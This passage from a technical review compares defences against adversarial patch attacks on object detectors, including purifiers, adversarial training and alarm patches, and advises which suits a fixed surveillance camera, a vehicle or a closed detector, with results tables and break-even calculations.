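| PBCAT | adaptive | 0.8 | 40.3 | 2% |
| Jedi | adaptive | 3.9 | 27.1 | 13% |
| LGS | adaptive | 0.3 | −13.2 | never pays |
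| NAPGuard | adaptive | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1% |
| NAPGuard | unaware | 0.02 | 45.20 | 0.04% |
| NutNet | unaware | 3.29 | 45.79 | 7% |
| DIFFender | unaware | 6.15 | 25.49 | 19% |

The break-even shares for NutNet and DIFFender are probably too low, because an attacker who knew about the purifier would reduce $g$. The share also doesn't measure how much protection a defence gives. Under adaptive attack, NAPGuard has a lower break-even share than PBCAT, but the detector reaches only 47.0% with NAPGuard, compared with 77.6% with PBCAT.

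Whether these defences help overall depends heavily on the images and the detector. On YOLOv7, NutNet and DIFFender lower the score with or without an attack. *AntiStyler* (2026) compares ten defences on COCO photographs, using average precision over all classes. With Faster R-CNN and a patch attack first designed for classifiers, NutNet lost 9.2 points on clean images and gained 4.8 on attacked ones, so it helps overall only if more than 66% of images are attacked. For DIFFender, the threshold was 86%. The paper also introduces its own purifier, which alters the image to make its texture less like random noise, then masks the pixels that change most. It lost nothing on clean images and gained 15.9 points on attacked ones. However, its designers ran the comparison and tuned its settings separately for each dataset, so a new camera may not give the same result.

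The formula also averages average precision, which is only roughly valid. Suppose a clean image has one person, whom the detector finds with a confidence of 0.6, so its average precision is 1. An attacked image has a false box at 0.9 and a correct one at 0.8, so its average precision is 0.5. The mean is 0.75, but ranking all three boxes together gives 0.67, because the false box also ranks above the correct box from the clean image.

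A more serious problem is that attackers choose which frames to attack. If a camera films someone with a patch for ten seconds a day, the attacked share is about 0.01%, and neither PBCAT nor NutNet pays on average. But those ten seconds may be the reason for having the camera. If a point of accuracy on an attacked frame is worth $w$ points on an ordinary one, the condition becomes

$$q>\frac{c}{c+wg}$$

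In the ten-second example, PBCAT is worth using when $w$ is above about 170, NutNet when it is above 620, and DIFFender when it is above 2,100. The camera's owner has to decide whether a missed intruder matters that much more than an ordinary missed detection.

### A fixed camera that watches for people

Adversarial training fits this case best. The camera has to find only people, and PBCAT lost just 0.8 points on that class. The trained detector also takes no longer to process each frame. In the adaptive clothing tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial training was the only kind of defence that scored above 6% on Faster R-CNN.

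The main risk is that the detector will miss people far from the camera, because they appear small and adversarial training lowers accuracy proportionally more on small objects. The owner should therefore measure how many people the trained detector finds near the camera and far from it, at the confidence threshold the alarm will use. In tests with printed patches, the owner should count results for complete walks towards the camera as well as for single frames.

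If retraining the detector is impractical, NutNet is a reasonable substitute. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced NutNet, targets real-time uses such as surveillance. NutNet trains on clean images, and a fixed camera produces plenty of them. Training on these images might reduce how often NutNet masks harmless background.

PAD does not fit, because it is far too slow for video and tended to mask people in photographs of printed patches.

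### A vehicle with a tight time limit

A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres per second. Based on the running times that Zheng and colleagues measured, it would travel about one metre further before each detection with NutNet, six metres with NAPGuard and 170 metres with DIFFender. DIFFender and PAD are clearly too slow for driving.

NutNet's delay depends on the hardware and the implementation. In *AntiStyler*'s tests, NutNet added only 2 ms per image to Faster R-CNN, raising the time from 43.2 ms to 45.2 ms, compared with an added 71 ms in the benchmark. A manufacturer has to time NutNet on the car's own computer, and should record the slowest frames as well as the average.

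Adversarial training adds no delay to detection, but it can lower accuracy on clean images, and a car has to recognise many kinds of object, some small and far away. AdvOD lost 12.9 points of clean AP50 on the 80 classes of COCO. If PBCAT lost as much, its gain of 19.4 points against small patches would outweigh the loss only when more than about 40% of images were attacked. Milder training would reduce the loss. On PASCAL VOC, the share of attacked images at which AdvOD's gain against whole-image noise equalled its clean loss was 25% with four training passes per batch and 16% with two.

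Mild adversarial training is therefore the better starting point for a vehicle, if the loss of accuracy on clean images is acceptable for distant pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A fast purifier is worth adding only if it also works on the car's full-resolution images, because PAD made attacks more successful on two of four high-resolution driving datasets.

*DisPatch* (2025) distinguishes defences that purify an image from those that reject it when they find a patch. Rejection suits a system that can request another photograph or call a guard. A moving car must still detect what is in front of it, so rejecting frames is useful only if other sensors can take over or the car can stop safely.

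### A detector that its owner cannot retrain

A company that buys a closed detector cannot access its weights, so it cannot use adversarial training unless the supplier does it, but it can add a purifier, which needs only the image. NAPGuard and SAC are the least risky to try because they hardly change clean accuracy, although they do little against adversarial clothing. *DisPatch* uses an inpainting diffusion model to turn the patch into harmless content. The model needs training only on clean images, but the buyer would have to check its speed, given how slow DIFFender is. Certified masking also works with a closed detector if the system has time for many runs per image.

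The buyer should not rely on results from other detectors. In *AntiStyler*'s tests with the same kind of patch, NutNet's break-even share was 66% on Faster R-CNN and 27% on DETR. At a minimum, the buyer should therefore test the purchased detector on both clean and attacked images, each with and without the purifier.

Testing against an adaptive attack is harder, because the buyer cannot compute gradients through the closed detector. The buyer can put the purifier in front of a similar open detector, optimise patches against the pair, and try the patches on the real system. A query-based search on the real system may then find weaknesses that the open detector does not share. The buyer has to repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the detector.

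### Spectral decomposition in front of a trained detector

A defender can also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained detector. The most thorough test of this is the work of Zhang and colleagues, whose purifier is called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It uses a wavelet transform, which measures contrast at several scales while keeping track of where in the image it occurs:

1. Convert the image to greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and divide it into blocks of two by two pixels. Call the upper pair $a$ and $b$ and the lower pair $c$ and $d$.
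2. In each block, calculate the contrast from left to right, $\frac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c)$, from top to bottom, $\frac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b)$, and along the diagonals, $\frac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$. Combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Average the result over neighbouring blocks, and mark every block above a threshold of 0.17.
4. Replace each block with the single value $\frac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$, which halves the image's width and height. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller image with twice the threshold, up to three levels in all.
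5. Blur the marked areas in the original image.
6. Run the detector on the original image and on three versions blurred using one, two and three levels, and merge the boxes.

Vertical stripes one pixel wide, with brightness alternating between 0.2 and 0.8, have a left-to-right contrast of ½ × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.6 in each block, so ASD marks them at the first level. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, every block is uniform and ASD finds nothing at the first level. At the second level, the values alternate between 0.4 and 1.6, and the contrast is 1.2, above the threshold of 0.34. Using several levels therefore lets ASD find both fine noise and the broad shapes of adversarial clothing.

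The last step matters because coarse levels can mistake a small person's outline for an attack and blur the whole person, who may still be visible in another version. But including the original image is a drawback in an appearing attack, because the detector would still report the false object in the unblurred version, and merging the boxes would normally keep it. The hiding attacks in the paper do not test this case.

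An attacker can evade ASD by using a pattern with little contrast. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with AdvOD's Faster R-CNN, which was trained to resist faint noise. These are the AP50 scores under adaptive attack, in per cent. AdvTshirt covers a larger area than AdvPatch.

| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
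| ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| AdvOD | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Both | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Against all four attacks, combining the defences gains more than the sum of their separate gains. For AdvTexture, ASD alone adds about 16 points and AdvOD alone 29, but together they add 70. This is probably because each defence stops patterns that would evade the other. Patterns strong enough to fool the trained detector had more contrast than ordinary image content at every scale the researchers measured, which makes them easier for ASD to find.

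Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They show that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the contrast at level $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. They conclude that a low-contrast attack must consist of small pixel changes, but this does not follow from the bound. A plain grey rectangle on a white shirt changes the pixels it covers by half the brightness range but has no contrast except at its edges. The case for the combination therefore rests on the experiments.

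ASD with AdvOD scores about ten points higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and slightly lower against AdvCaT. A rough comparison is fair because the two papers share authors and attack methods, and their undefended detectors score almost the same. Zhang and colleagues did not test ASD with PBCAT. That combination might score higher still, or ASD might add less to PBCAT than to AdvOD because PBCAT already trains on stronger patterns. They also did not test against Texture3D, which defeated AdvOD.

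The full version raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 ms on one graphics card, mainly because the detector runs four times. With a single blurred version, the system takes 23.3 ms and scores 78.91% against AdvPatch. This faster setup would suit a vehicle better.

### When a purifier undoes the gain

Adding a purifier to a trained detector can also make it worse. Suppose the trained detector finds the person in a share $d$ of attacked images. The purifier repairs a share $r$ of the failures and spoils a share $e$ of the successes. It helps only when $(1-d)r>de$, or

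$$d<\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $r=0.3$ and $e=0.1$, the limit is 75%. The purifier raises the share of people detected from 40% to 54%, but lowers it from 80% to 78%. To improve a better detector, the purifier must make fewer mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues added eight defences in front of or inside adversarially trained detectors. The table shows average AP50 over the same four attacks, all adaptive. FD-JPEG was designed for faint noise across the whole image, and removes fine detail by compressing the image.

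| Added defence | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| FD-JPEG | 31.4 | 19.4 | 38.1 |
| IDBD | 31.3 | 20.3 | 42.0 |
| SAC | 32.9 | 21.1 | 41.5 |
| Jedi | 42.9 | 21.6 | 45.0 |
| APE | 44.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 30.4 | 46.0 |
| LGS | 46.9 | 30.7 | 53.1 |
| ASD | 68.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |

The effect of LGS depends on the detector it is paired with. It lowered AP50 against AdvPatch from 36.99% to 24.76% with an ordinary Faster R-CNN, but raised it from 55.46% to 63.27% with the adversarially trained one.

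On YOLOv8, six of the eight additions lowered the average, but largely because of one score. The trained detector alone reached 43.50% against AdvTshirt, but only between 20% and 26% with any of the six added. The six work in quite different ways, and SAC barely changed the score on clean images or under AdvPatch, so it is odd that they all did so much harm here. The attack on the detector alone may have been poorly optimised. Without AdvTshirt, only FD-JPEG and SAC still lower the average.

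The harm is clearer with Jedi, which lowered the adversarially trained YOLOv8's clean AP50 from 66.25% to 49.27% and the adversarially trained FCOS's score against AdvCaT from 18.33% to 9.48%. A defender who already has an adversarially trained detector should therefore add a purifier only after testing the two together against attacks optimised for the combination.

### An alarm instead of a repair

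Some systems only need to know that an attack is happening. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, paste patches of their own into the image to expose the attacker's. They use the fact that a hidden person usually leaves a trace in the detector's raw output, in the form of a box whose score is too low to report. For YOLO detectors, they look for unreported boxes with a score above 0.05 and put one of two defensive patches near each:

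- A *canary* is a picture of an object such as a zebra, optimised so that the detector recognises it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the zebra, the system raises an alarm.
- A *woodpecker* is a pattern optimised to counteract adversarial patches. If a person appears in the output who was not there before, the system raises an alarm.

The combined version tries the canary first and uses the woodpecker only if the canary raises no alarm. It skips both if it finds no low-scoring box. In a test with four attacks and five detectors, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.964, and it took about 0.1 seconds per image.

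False alarms are the main obstacle to using the defensive patches on live video. The combined version raised an alarm on 5.5% of clean images, and the woodpecker alone on 1.4%. If 100 frames in a million contained an attack, the combined version would raise about 55,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. An operator would have to wait for alarms in several frames before acting, or train the patches for one camera. When Feng and colleagues trained the patches this way, using 20 images per scene, they had no false alarms in their tests.

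The defence varies its patches at random to resist adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew the system evaded a single canary in a fixed position in 338 of 488 images, and a fixed woodpecker in 228. No attack succeeded when the system chose among three canaries and two positions, or placed the woodpecker on a random side. This is encouraging, but it is surprising that every attack failed. If the attacker had a 47% chance of evading the woodpecker in each of its two positions, and the chances were independent, about 107 images should still have evaded both. The changes to the attacker's patch needed to evade one position may conflict with those needed for the other, or the attack may have been too weak to find patches that evade both.

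An attacker could also try to remove the low-scoring box, since the system treats an image without one as clean. In a test on 40 images, this required enlarging the patch from 22% of the person's area to 105% on average. Feng and colleagues consider a patch that large impractical. It is impractical as a board, but adversarial clothing already covers most of the body, so the defence needs testing against such clothing.

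This method suits a staffed surveillance camera better than a vehicle, because a guard can look at the picture when the alarm sounds. It leaves the detector's weights unchanged, but the defender needs the detector's low-scoring boxes to run it and its gradients to make the patches, and a closed product that returns only its final boxes provides neither.
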